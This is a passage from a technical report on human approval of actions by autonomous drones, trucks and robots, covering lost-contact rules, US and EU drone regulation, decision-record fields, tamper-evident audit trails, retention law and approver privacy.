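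There is usually time for a person to approve a water drop. The XPRIZE Wildfire competition challenges teams to find and suppress a fire within ten minutes, in an area of 1,000 square kilometres, while leaving decoy fires alone. An approval that took one minute would use a tenth of that time. It might also be the best protection against dropping water on a harmless fire, such as a barbecue. In a remote area with no crews or houses, a commander could give a standing authorisation for the day's drops and avoid that delay.

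Spraying from a ground robot needs a different rule for lost contact. Suppose a robot is cooling a gas tank next to a fire when the radio fails. If the robot shuts its spray valve, normally the safe state, the tank may heat up and explode. The officer who approves the spraying should therefore decide at the start whether the robot keeps spraying or stops if contact is lost. Near live electrical equipment, it should stop.

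Force against a person is the hardest case. In 2016, Dallas police used a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot to carry explosives to a gunman who had killed five officers, and the blast killed him. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 3 for a policy that would have let police use robots this way only when the risk to life was imminent and outweighed any other option for using force. The police said they had no plans to arm robots with guns, but might fit them with explosive charges.

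The dispute was partly about who could approve the use of robots for deadly force. An amendment limited that power to the chief, the assistant chief and the deputy chief of special operations, and officers first had to try other tactics or conclude that these would not work. A week later, after protests, the board reversed its vote and barred deadly force by robots while a committee reconsidered.

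Restricting approval to three senior people makes it clear who is answerable, but it fits badly with the condition that the danger must be imminent. There may be no time to reach a deputy chief when a gunman is about to shoot, and if there is time, negotiators may have other options. The Dallas case suggests that both conditions can sometimes be met, since the gunman was cornered for hours and still dangerous, but such cases must be rare. The senior officer would also be relying on a robot's camera and a radio report. A city that allows such force should therefore require a second approval from the commander at the scene, who can say whether a hostage has moved into the next room.

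A standing authorisation is unsuitable here because nobody can write down in advance the conditions that would justify killing a particular person. A veto system, in which the charge fires unless someone objects, is worse. If contact fails, the charge must stay inert, and the approval must expire so that the charge cannot go off when the link is restored.

### The proposed US rule for flights beyond sight

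Most US drone operators need an individual waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight. The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, in August 2025. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the final version had been under White House regulatory review since 10 July and was still under review on 8 December, a day after Congress's deadline. The details below come from the proposal and may change.

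The proposal removes the pilot as the person in charge. The FAA says this is because the industry increasingly relies "on technology rather than human interaction or intervention" for safe flight (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). Responsibility moves to the organisation, which must fill two roles described in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety, security and training, and flight coordinators oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither role requires a pilot's certificate. In this report's terms, the coordinator is a supervisor and often an approver, while the operations supervisor is closer to the person who writes the standing authorisations.

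Pilot Institute, a training company, adds that a coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience on the specific model. Staff could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 a week. A fire service should set its own stricter limits, because five hours may be enough to learn the controls but is very little practice at judging emergencies, and 14 hours is a long time to stay alert at a screen.

The proposal sets no maximum number of drones per person. Nilsson (2025) explains in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that a coordinator must not have more drones than they can manage safely in both normal and emergency conditions. The manufacturer would publish a ratio of drones to people in its manual, according to Pilot Institute, and the FAA would review, case by case, plans to fly several drones.

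Emergency conditions should determine how many drones one coordinator supervises. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a coordinator watches five drones that rarely need help, and a sudden storm forces all of them to divert. If each diversion takes 40 seconds to approve, the fifth drone waits 160 seconds for its turn and flies 2.4 kilometres in that time at 15 metres per second. Either the coordinator must supervise fewer drones, or the drones must be able to divert without approval.

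Public safety work would come under a "civic interest" permit. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) says the permit requires a government contract and limits operators to 25 active aircraft of up to 110 pounds each, and to the third of five population density categories. The 25-aircraft limit applies to the whole operation, not to each coordinator. Pilot Institute notes that permit holders could fly over denser areas in an emergency, but operators would have to apply for the permit at least 120 days ahead. The permit would matter mainly to companies that fly on behalf of public agencies, because it is not meant to replace the authorisations those agencies already hold.

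The FAA's proposed rule would require a record of each flight, including the date, time and duration, the aircraft's registration number, the purpose, the path with its altitudes, the landing location and the names of the staff assigned to the flight. Operators would also report events such as unplanned landings, loss of control or communication, and damage above $500. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* (2025) gives much the same list.

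These records would show where a drone went and who was on duty, but not necessarily who approved a particular descent, what that person saw, or which launches someone refused. An operator could therefore comply fully without keeping any decision records.

The rules on avoiding other aircraft matter most at wildfires. Drones would have to give way to every crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position, but in many places they would have priority over those that do not. CSIS points out that drones would need equipment to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. It argues that population density is a poor guide to the risk of a mid-air collision. Wildfires, for example, often burn where few people live but draw many low-flying aircraft. A firefighting helicopter with a broken transmitter could then meet a drone that cannot detect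 it.

AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports in *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule* that firefighting pilots are among the groups that sought changes to the proposed rule. The FAA took further comments on right of way in January 2026. Regardless of the final text, an incident commander should keep requiring the air supervisor's approval rather than rely on right-of-way rules to separate drones from aircraft.

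### The European rules

European Union law leaves police, firefighting and search-and-rescue flights to national rules, unless a country chooses to apply the EU's. A fire service there has to start with its own aviation authority, and two neighbouring services that cross a border to help each other may find different limits. Other operators, such as a company delivering defibrillators, generally need an authorisation to fly beyond sight, based on a risk assessment such as the SORA method described earlier. An operator with a "light UAS operator certificate" can approve some of its own operations, which comes close to a standing authorisation from the regulator. Under EU drone rules, operators in this category keep records of their flights and any unusual events for at least three years. (The EU's AI Act deals separately with software that dispatches emergency services.)

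### Lives lost to delay and to haste

The case for removing approvals is strongest for cardiac arrest. By a common estimate, the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10% for each minute without resuscitation or a defibrillator. A 41-second approval would therefore reduce that chance by about 5 to 7%, and the approver could add little to the information from the emergency call. A standing authorisation is better here.

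Schierbeck and colleagues (2023) studied 211 real alerts for suspected cardiac arrest in Sweden, in which drones took off 72 times and delivered 58 defibrillators. In the 55 cases where they could compare arrival times, the drone arrived before the ambulance 37 times, by a median of 3 minutes and 14 seconds. A slow approval could use up a fifth of that useful lead. But no drone took off on the other 139 alerts, so a service that wants to save more lives should find out why before it tries to shorten approval by a few seconds.

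The evidence for drones that only carry cameras is weaker. A pilot programme in Oceanside, California, halved response times for top-priority calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026). But response times alone do not show how many people the drones save, because a camera can't treat anyone and the benefit depends on what crews do with the video. FireRescue1's *CPSE report examines Drone as First Responder program adoption* (2026) describes fire departments that use live video to adjust their response, which could mean sending a second engine sooner or calling one back.

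The same figures leave out the harm caused by haste, because it often falls on other people. If the damaged Super Scooper would have made five drops an hour for eight hours a day, three days out of action would mean 120 lost drops (an invented estimate), a loss that no photograph of the fire could justify. A minute's delay is worth accepting to avoid a mistaken drop on a ground crew or a charge set off beside a hostage, since neither can be undone.

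The argument for speed is strongest for launches that carry help and weakest for actions that could injure people who are not yet in danger. For cases in between, a service can measure the delay by logging when the drone was ready, when the approver answered and when the drone left on each call. If approval adds 30 seconds to every launch and the pilots never refuse one, the chief should replace launch-by-launch approval with a standing authorisation so that the pilots can concentrate on the descent.

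## Recording executed and denied actions

An emergency service can measure the delay from approval using the three times it logs for each drone launch. An investigator explaining a death needs much more, including what the approver saw and whether the machine did what the approver allowed. Operators can't recover most of this after an accident, so their software has to record it at the time, for both refused and approved requests.

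### The fields of a decision record

| Field | What goes in it | What an investigator can find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | A running number, and the number of any earlier request for the same action | Is a record missing? Has someone already refused this? |
| Machine and versions | The machine's identity and the versions of its planner, AI model, map and site rules | Which machine and software produced the proposal? |
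| Proposed action | Action type, path or target, speed and duration | What exactly did someone have to decide? |
| Evidence and its age | The sensor data behind the plan, when the sensors captured it, and any known gaps | What did the planner rely on, and was it out of date? |
| Rule applied | The site rule that allowed, blocked or held the action | Why did a person decide this, or why not? |
| Approver | The person who decided, or who set the rule | Who is answerable? |
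| Approver's screen | The screen as it appeared, with its pictures and warnings | What could the approver have known? |
| Decision and reason | Allowed, changed, refused, blocked or expired, and why | What did the approver think was safe or unsafe? |
| Times | Request, opening, decision, start and end of the movement | Did the approver have time? Did the decision come before the movement? |
| What the machine did | Measured path and speed, and the check of the effect | Did the movement match the decision? |
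| Fallback | The safe state or substitute action | What happened instead, and was that safe? |

The software should save an image of the screen the approver saw. Storing only links to the map and camera pictures saves space, but the software then has to redraw the screen when someone asks for it. If the site has updated the map since the decision, the redrawn screen could show an investigator a fence or a blind spot that the approver never saw.

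Some of the best evidence never passes through the gate software. When the yard controller radioed the crane driver before letting truck 27 pass crane 7, the driver's answer was probably better evidence than all the camera pictures. The record should name the person the controller called, and the site should keep the radio recording for as long as it keeps the record.

The time at which the approver opened the request shows how long she looked at it before answering. Without that time, a reply 41 seconds after the request could mean that she studied it for 37 seconds, or that it waited in the queue for 35 seconds and she looked at it for six.

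The software should store each event as it happens, because a crash would erase a record that was waiting to be saved at the end. It should also save the decision before it allows the movement. If storage fails, the gate should hold gated actions, since nobody could later show who had allowed them, but safety functions must never wait for a record to be saved. An emergency service may reasonably make an exception for a drone carrying a defibrillator and keep the record on the drone until storage works again.

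### Three sample records

These invented records come from the same few minutes at the terminal. All three trucks run planner 8.2 with map 311 and site rules 14.

| | Record 501 | Record 502 | Record 503 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | Truck 27 | Truck 12 | Truck 8 |
| Proposed action | Pass crane 7 in the opposite lane, 60 m, up to 10 km/h | Pass a dark object at block B, 20 m, up to 5 km/h | Pass crane 4 in the opposite lane, 60 m, up to 10 km/h |
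| Evidence and its age | Cameras and laser scan, 0.2 s old | Cameras and laser scan, 0.2 s old, object not identified | Cameras and laser scan, 0.3 s old |
| Rule applied | A person approves any use of the opposite lane | A person approves passing an unidentified object | A person approves any use of the opposite lane |
| Approver | Controller 14 | Controller 9 | None |
| Approver's screen | Saved | Saved | Nobody opened the request |
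| Decision and reason | Allowed: crane driver confirmed by radio that the crane will stay put | Refused: lamp-post camera shows someone crouching | Expired: controller 9 busy with truck 12, controller 14 on a break |
| Times | Requested 14:02:10, opened 14:02:14, allowed 14:02:51, moved 14:02:54 to 14:03:16 | Requested 14:05:30, opened 14:05:33, refused 14:05:52 | Requested 14:05:40, expired 14:07:10 |
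| What the truck did | Stayed inside the approved corridor | Stood still | Stood still |
| Fallback | None needed | Locked until the worker releases it | Brakes on, new request in record 506 |

Read alone, record 501 suggests an ordinary afternoon. Record 502 shows that a truck would have driven towards a person if its request had not been refused. Record 503 shows that this one refusal left truck 8 without an approver, because controller 9 was still getting the person out of the road. If controller 9 had opened truck 8's request and let it expire, the more likely explanation would be that the picture was hard to judge, and more staff might not have helped.

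### Other lists of what to record

Four published lists overlap with these fields, but each had a different purpose and leaves something out.

Or proposes nine fields for comparing automatic checks on different robots: the sensor inputs, the proposed action, the estimated state, the reliability of that estimate, the constraints in force, the decision, the fallback, the timing, and a trace of versions and reason codes. This is the closest match, but it has no field for an approver or for what the machine did afterwards.

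In its catalogue of security controls for computer systems, the US standards institute NIST says an audit record should establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. These details are enough to prove that a particular controller approved an action, but not to judge whether the controller should have approved it.

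ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, are writing a general standard for AI logs. Their draft, *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025), says that an entry can contain a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity level. It lists human oversight as one of the triggers for logging and allows free-form entries such as screenshots. Because the format has to suit hospital software as well as trucks, each site still has to decide what data to record. The draft also notes that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", so a site should review its fields after a few months. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had just reached its final draft in June 2026.

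Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in 2017, modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), it would store the internal states of the software that evaluates the ethics of a robot's choices, so that investigators could find out why the robot made a wrong decision. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for these recorders in robots that interact with people.

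The draft has separate fields for the position the software demanded of each motor and the position the motor reached. An investigator can use these to tell a bad command from a good one that the machine failed to carry out. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect how the robot behaves. But the field for the robot's decision and the reason for it is optional, like nearly all the sensor fields. A recorder could meet the draft's requirements with little more than times and checksums in its operating records.

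| | Or | NIST | ISO/IEC draft | Winfield and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed action | Yes | Only as a type of event | Can go in the data | Optional decision code |
| Reliability of the evidence | Yes | No | Can go in the data | Raw sensor values, optional |
| Who approved | No | Yes | Source can be a user | No |
| What the approver saw | No | No | Screenshots possible | No |
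| What the machine did | No | Outcome | Outputs | Motor positions, optional |

### Why refusals and expiries matter

One reason to record a refusal is that it may be a near miss. If controllers deny trucks passage at the same corner four times in a month because someone is working there, the site can move the work or close the lane before anyone gets hurt.

The operator also needs records of refusals for the cost test for a gate. That test depends on p, the share of proposed actions that are unsafe, which nobody can estimate from approved actions alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that approvers refuse 114 of 10,000 requests, and a reviewer finds that 14 of those were unsafe and the other 100 were safe. Planted tests show that approvers catch 70% of unsafe requests, so there were probably about 20 unsafe requests in all, and p is about 0.002. Approvers therefore let about six unsafe requests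 through. Without the refusal records, the operator would know about only those of the six that ended in a collision.

An approval rate also means little unless the operator states what it is a share of. If approvers allow 900 requests, refuse 20 and leave 80 to expire, they approve 98% of the requests they answer but only 90% of those they receive. The difference is a staffing problem, which the records will not show if the software deletes expired requests. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European logging standard from May 2026, defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur, and an approval that never came fits that definition well.

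Repeated requests are the most worrying case. Suppose an approver refuses an unsafe movement 70% of the time, and the truck sends the same request to a different approver after each refusal. If the approvers' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that someone allows the movement is 30% after one request, 1 − 0.7³ = 66% after three, and 83% after five. People can do this too, for example by waiting until a stricter colleague goes on a break. If the trail contains only approvals, an auditor sees just one approved movement. Linking each repeat to the earlier request makes the pattern easy to find, and the gate can also show the next approver "refused twice since 14:00".

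Or defines measures for automatic checks, and these measures need the same data. The intervention rate is the share of invalid proposals that the check stops, changes or passes to a person, and the false block rate is the corresponding share of valid proposals. A separate measure counts only interventions that come before the machine is committed to the action. For example, if a check intervenes in 160 of 200 invalid proposals but 20 of those interventions come too late, the intervention rate is 80% and the timely intervention rate is 70%. An operator can't calculate any of these if its software discards blocked proposals or the times it blocked them.

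Legal risk is a poor reason to keep fewer records of refusals. A company's lawyers may object that these records show what the company knew. If a truck later hits someone at the corner with four refusals, the family's lawyer will ask why nobody acted. That risk is real, but courts can also punish a company for failing to look, and the controllers would remember the refusals anyway. A company can better protect itself by giving each cluster of refusals an owner and a date, and recording what that person changed.

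### What European law requires

| Source | What it requires | Minimum period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.1.9 | The machine collects evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration | None stated |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 | The control system allows a tracing log of data about interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale or first use | Five years after the upload |
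| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 | In machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy, the control system allows recording of data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection |
| AI Act, Article 12 | A high-risk AI system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | None stated |
| AI Act, Article 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
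| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, keeps the logs under its control on the same terms | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise |

The rows on machinery come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). The regulation also requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to provide that information at any time in an easily accessible form. The version field in a decision record can therefore be copied from the information the machine provides.

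These duties cover less than they seem to. The one-year requirement concerns software that performs a safety function, such as detecting people. It does not cover the planner's proposals or the approver's answers, unless the manufacturer has given the planner or the gate a safety function. A maker that freezes its AI model before delivery might also argue that the machine is not self-evolving. The regulation excludes aircraft, seagoing ships and machinery designed specially for police use, so its log duties don't reach a police drone at all. (Drone flight records have rules of their own.)

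Under the AI Act, *Article 12 Record-keeping* (European Union, 2024) requires logs that help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to monitor it after sale, and to monitor its operation. *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (European Union, 2024) requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers and requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

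In July 2026 the EU changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German safety standards commission KAN, the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will in future appear only in the Machinery Regulation. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that only certain provisions of the AI Act still apply directly to such AI, and that the Commission must transfer the relevant requirements to the Machinery Regulation. For a truck or a robot arm, Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act are therefore mostly a guide to what the Commission may write. They remain directly relevant to high-risk AI outside machinery, such as software that dispatches ambulances.

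The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), also narrows what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. According to its introduction, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI intended solely for automation or efficiency does not count. A provider could describe a planner in those terms even though its mistakes can kill people, as long as separate hardware protects them.

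The AI Act does require some logs to identify the people who check a result. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, points out that this applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Neither law similarly requires operators to record who approved the movement of a 100-tonne machine, so an operator could comply with both without keeping any decision records.

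### The word "exclusively" after an accident

The Machinery Regulation allows the five-year log and the one-year data to be used "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine, and only when a competent national authority makes a reasoned request.

Suppose a robot arm with a self-evolving control system kills a technician. The authority that checks products can request the data to find out whether the arm met the regulation's safety requirements. The clause gives no such right to the police, the employer, the insurer or the technician's family. On a strict reading, nobody may use the data for any other purpose, even to prevent another accident. On a milder reading, the clause limits only what manufacturers must provide under the regulation, and courts and accident investigators keep their powers under national law. The wording does not settle which reading is correct, so an operator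 would be unwise to depend on the milder one.

Whether a machine met its requirements is also a narrower question than what caused a death. The arm may have met all of them, and the technician may have died because a shift leader approved a restart based on the wrong picture. CEN's draft standard for the AI Act is similarly narrow. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to verify from the logs that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

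The retention periods are also a problem. Fourteen months after an accident, the authority could still learn which safety software the arm was running, but the data on that software's decisions may be gone. Serious cases often take longer than that. The court judgment on Pala'amo Kalati's death at Auckland came more than two years after the accident.

The clause governs how manufacturers build control systems, so it does not stop an operator from keeping its own decision records, and doing so is the best way round the problem. The operator should state from the start that accident investigation is one of the records' purposes, and its purchase contract should give it a copy of the machine data it needs. CEN's draft has a sensible rule for irreversible harm, which is to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. If a mobile robot cracks a storage rack in January and the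 rack collapses in October, a log kept for only six months will have been deleted before the collapse.

### Protecting the trail

An audit trail is useful to an outsider only if the operator could not have quietly rewritten it.

Clocks come first, because a wrong clock can make an approved action look unapproved. Truck 27 moved three seconds after the controller allowed the crossing, but if its clock were five seconds slow, its log would put the start at 14:02:49, two seconds before the decision. A clock that is off by 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day, so the site should synchronise all its clocks with one source many times a day and log each correction. Winfield and colleagues store both the robot's time and the recorder's time in every operating record, which lets an investigator correct for the difference. Logging in universal time also helps, because local clocks repeat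 an hour when summer time ends.

Sequence numbers reveal missing records. The gate should assign the number when a request arrives, before anyone decides on it. If it numbers only finished decisions, a refusal can disappear without leaving a gap. Each truck should also number its own requests, because a request that never reaches the gate gets no number there.

**Hash chaining** reveals changed records. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and in a chain each fingerprint also depends on the one before it. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which turns a record of any length into 64 characters. In a simplified version, each sample record's code is its number followed by 1 for allowed, 2 for refused or 3 for expired. The software multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the new code, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new fingerprint.

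| Record | As a number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 501, allowed | 5011 | 0 × 31 + 5011 = 5,011 | 26 |
| 502, refused | 5022 | 26 × 31 + 5022 = 5,828 | 843 |
| 503, expired | 5033 | 843 × 31 + 5033 = 31,166 | 259 |

Suppose someone changes record 502 from refused to allowed. Its number becomes 5021 and its fingerprint becomes 842. This changes the fingerprint of record 503 from 259 to 228, even though nobody edited that record. Anyone who wrote down 259 beforehand can tell that the records have changed.

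Anyone can easily invent a false record that has the right fingerprint under the toy rule, but nobody has published a practical way to do this with SHA-256. The draft by Winfield and colleagues uses a simpler checksum for each record, without a chain. The checksum detects accidental damage, but someone who edits a record on purpose can calculate a new one to match.

Whoever controls the whole chain can change record 502 and recalculate everything after it. The site should therefore send its latest fingerprint every hour to an outsider, such as the harbour authority, the insurer or the union. The 64-character fingerprint reveals nothing about the records, but the site can no longer rewrite anything older than an hour without risking discovery.

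An independent copy is still necessary, because a fingerprint shows that a record has changed but not what it originally contained. The copy should leave the machine within minutes, in case a fire or a crash destroys the original. A different administrator should manage it on storage that does not allow changes.

**The machine controller's own log** provides a check on the gate because the controller, which drives the motors, can record every start, whatever caused it. Suppose the controllers record 1,012 starts of gated movements in a day and the trail contains 1,011 approvals that led to a start. The extra start may be a maintenance run, a lost record or an unapproved execution, and someone has to find out which. An approval without a start also needs an explanation, since the approved work may never have happened. Deng and colleagues compare four entries for software agents, and the same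 four would work for a truck: the decision, the command the software generated, the command it sent and the actual effect. The earliest mismatch shows where to look for the fault.

These protections show at most that the records are complete and that nobody has changed them since the software wrote them. They protect false entries as well as true ones, and they cannot prove that the camera was pointing the right way, that the person at controller 14's desk was controller 14, or that she looked at the picture before she pressed the button. If a technician drives the truck from a laptop that bypasses both the gate and the controller's logging, the records may contain no entry at all. A site therefore also needs personal logins, cameras that the fleet software does not control, and people who compare the records with what happened in the yard.

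### How much storage the records need

Text records take up little storage compared with video. In a hypothetical example, a large terminal makes 50,000 gate decisions a day, nearly all under standing authorisations, and keeps a 4 kB record of each. It also saves 1,000 sensor clips a day of 100 MB each. The text records take up 200 MB a day and the clips 100 GB.

| | Per day | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
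| 50,000 records of 4 kB | 200 MB | 73 GB |
| 1,000 clips of 100 MB | 100 GB | 36.5 TB |

The clips take 500 times as much space as the records. Five years of records come to 365 GB, which fits on one ordinary drive, so saving space is no good reason to delete refusals. The terminal could keep every clip for 90 days, which takes 9 TB, and after that keep only the clips of refused, expired and aborted actions and a random sample of the rest. If that leaves 50 clips a day, they add about 1.8 TB a year. The record should contain each clip's fingerprint so that an investigator can check that a clip is the original and see that a deleted clip once existed.

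Recorders on the machines themselves can lose evidence when their memory fills. In the design by Winfield and colleagues, the newest records then overwrite the oldest. If a truck's recorder holds 2 TB and the truck produces 40 GB an hour, the memory lasts 50 hours. If that truck had an accident at 6 p.m. on Friday and stayed in service, its recorder would overwrite the evidence by 8 p.m. on Sunday. A collision or an emergency stop should therefore make the recorder copy the preceding minutes to protected memory, and the site's accident procedure should suspend all routine deletion. ISO/IEC's draft requires the technical documentation to specify how the system handles failures, such as a log that runs out of memory, and buyers should ask to see that specification.

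### The privacy of approvers and bystanders

These records show how long each decision took, who made it and what was on the screen. The clips also show lashers, lorry drivers and, in the case of drones, people in their gardens. Workers have good reason to object. A manager could use the records to rank approvers by speed, and since the quickest way to climb such a ranking is to press "allow" without looking, this would make the approval gate less safe.

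An operator can reply that the same records protect the approver. Suppose truck 27 had hit someone in the shaded area behind the crane's leg. If the company had only the controller's name beside the word "allowed", it could easily blame her. The saved screen would let her show that none of her pictures covered that spot and that three other requests were waiting. This argument is strong, but only if she can obtain the records. An operator that makes it should give approvers and their representatives the right to see every record that concerns them.

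European data protection law lets an employer collect personal data only for stated purposes, and keep only what those purposes need for only as long as they need it. In Germany, a works council also has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees. Most workers would probably accept "investigating accidents and improving the gate" as a purpose, but "assessing performance" is a different one. ISO/IEC's draft similarly requires organisations to consider the different purposes for which people use logs when protecting the information.

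Replacing names with numbers, as in the sample records, only partly hides who made each decision. If three controllers work each shift, anyone with the roster can identify controller 14. Rules about access matter more. A site could let managers see only totals for the whole team, and let a safety officer outside the management line open individual records after an incident, with a workers' representative present. The system should log each time someone opens an individual record.

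The hardest conflict is over checks on individuals. Team totals can't show which controller has started answering in four seconds without reading the requests. Airlines have faced the same problem with flight recorder data. European aviation rules require their flight data monitoring programmes to be non-punitive and to protect the people whose data they use. A terminal could follow this example by having the safety officer speak to the controller privately and look first at the workload and screen design. The employer would agree in writing not to discipline anyone for response times alone, but the agreement wouldn't cover deliberate acts, such as using a colleague's login.

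Deleting a name from a hash-chained record changes the record and breaks the chain. To avoid this, the site can keep the name in a separate file and chain only a fingerprint of it. The fingerprint must be calculated from both the name and a long random number stored beside it. Otherwise, anyone with the staff list could calculate the fingerprint of each name until one matched. When the retention period ends, the site deletes the name and the random number, and the chain remains valid. The site should also blur faces in the video copies it uses for training and keep the originals accessible only to investigators until their own deletion date.

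## Showing compliance before the machine enters service

Before a machine starts work, its maker has to show that it meets product safety law, and the operator has to show that the site can use it safely. The sensible order is to identify the law that covers the machine, list that law's requirements, attach evidence to each one, test the machine, have an independent body assess it where the law demands that, and declare conformity. The European Union needs the most attention now because its new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and limits what a remote supervisor may do.

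### Which law covers the machine

| Machine | Main EU product law |
| --- | --- |
| Terminal truck that stays inside the yard | Machinery Regulation |
| Robot arm or mobile robot in a factory | Machinery Regulation |
| Ground robot for a fire service | Machinery Regulation |
| Ground robot designed specially for the police | None of these, so national rules |
| Drone | Aviation law |
| Ship without a crew | Maritime law |
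| Software that dispatches ambulances | AI Act |

A truck that leaves the yard may need a further approval. A separate European Union regulation covers self-propelled machinery that sometimes travels on public roads, mostly between workplaces. It does not cover the equipment that machinery tows. An operator whose truck must cross a public road between two yards should first find out whether it needs this approval, because the answer may change the route.

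The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006, and the date the maker first supplies each machine determines which one applies. Dennis Eagle's *APM Terminals Maasvlakte II, Embotech and Terberg expand Automated Terminal Tractor fleet* (2026) reports that a Rotterdam terminal has ten automated tractors and plans to have 30. Any of the other 20 that the makers supply after 20 January will have to meet the new regulation, even if they look identical to the first ten. Type-examination certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire, but they can't show that a tractor meets requirements the directive didn't contain.

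### Who counts as the manufacturer

The manufacturer carries most of the duties, and an operator can become a manufacturer without intending to. Under the European Union's definition, anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use is its manufacturer. If a port buys a tractor from one company and driving software from another and combines them itself, the port has to assess the risks, compile the technical file and sign the declaration. The definition of machinery also includes several machines arranged and controlled to work as a whole. Trucks and automated cranes under one control system may therefore need a joint risk assessment and declaration, in addition to those for each machine.

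A change after delivery can have the same effect. A "substantial modification" is one that the manufacturer did not plan, creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and requires either new protective devices involving changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. A software update that the manufacturer planned doesn't count. Adding another company's approval gate to an existing truck might count if it opens a new route to the motors, so the port should get the truck maker's written agreement before adding one.

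### What a remote supervisor may do

Annex III of the regulation lists the health and safety requirements. Section 3.2.4 covers the "supervisory function" of autonomous mobile machinery, through which a supervisor receives information from the machine and gives it limited orders. It sets four main conditions:

- The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
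- These commands may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are operational.
- The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation, and an alert when a situation needs intervention.
- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

"Allow truck 27 to pass crane 7 in the opposite lane" is not on the list of commands. The best argument for permitting it is that the truck has planned the path itself and is standing still, so the controller's approval is a remote start. The regulation also lets a machine in automatic mode restart without intervention if this is not hazardous, and an approval gate only delays that restart. One could reply that "start" means switching the truck into autonomous operation rather than choosing between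 its movements. The first reading seems better, but no court has ruled on it, so the manufacturer should explain its reading in the technical file.

| What the approver wants to do | Does it fit? |
| --- | --- |
| Stop the truck | Yes |
| Let the truck start a path that it has planned within its permitted area | Probably, as a remote start |
| Send the truck to a waiting bay because it is blocking a fire road | Yes, if the bay is a safe position |
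| Draw a different path round the crane | Probably not |
| Raise the speed limit or switch off a scanner | No |

An approver can refuse the path and let the truck propose another. If the truck can't find one, someone can drive it remotely, but that person is then a "driver" under the regulation, and other requirements apply. For example, a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a set time.

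The regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor has ordered the action, so the manufacturer can't rely on approval to make a movement safe. It has to show that the truck can use the opposite lane safely with its own brakes and scanners. If the risk assessment depends on the controller noticing a pedestrian, the truck does not meet the requirement, however good the controller is. Approval can still reduce the remaining risk and prevent losses that the truck's scanners can't detect, such as a blocked quay.

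Because the supervisor must have a view of the working area, the gate's software should disable "allow" and leave "refuse" working if a camera picture freezes. The requirement also makes it difficult to restart 40 stopped trucks with one button, because the supervisor would have to see all 40 working areas. A standing authorisation avoids this problem if each truck restarts itself in automatic mode after its own checks, but only where the manufacturer has shown that an automatic restart is safe.

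The fourth condition is hard to apply when a link fails halfway through a crossing. It was probably safer for the truck in the earlier example to spend another 11 seconds leaving the opposite lane than to stop there. On a strict reading, the truck must not operate without the supervisory function. But the regulation also requires that losing the network connection not create a hazard, and stopping in the path of another truck could create one. A reasonable solution is to treat the last 11 seconds as part of shutting down, limit them to reaching the nearest safe position, and have the assessor accept this in writing. A site that can't get that agreement should add waiting places along the lane or make the link more reliable.

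The remote start of a fixed robot arm comes under the general rules on control devices and starting, not Section 3.2.4. Under these rules, either an operator at the controls must be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or the machine must be unable to start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning that leaves people time to get out or prevent the start.

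### Turning requirements into evidence

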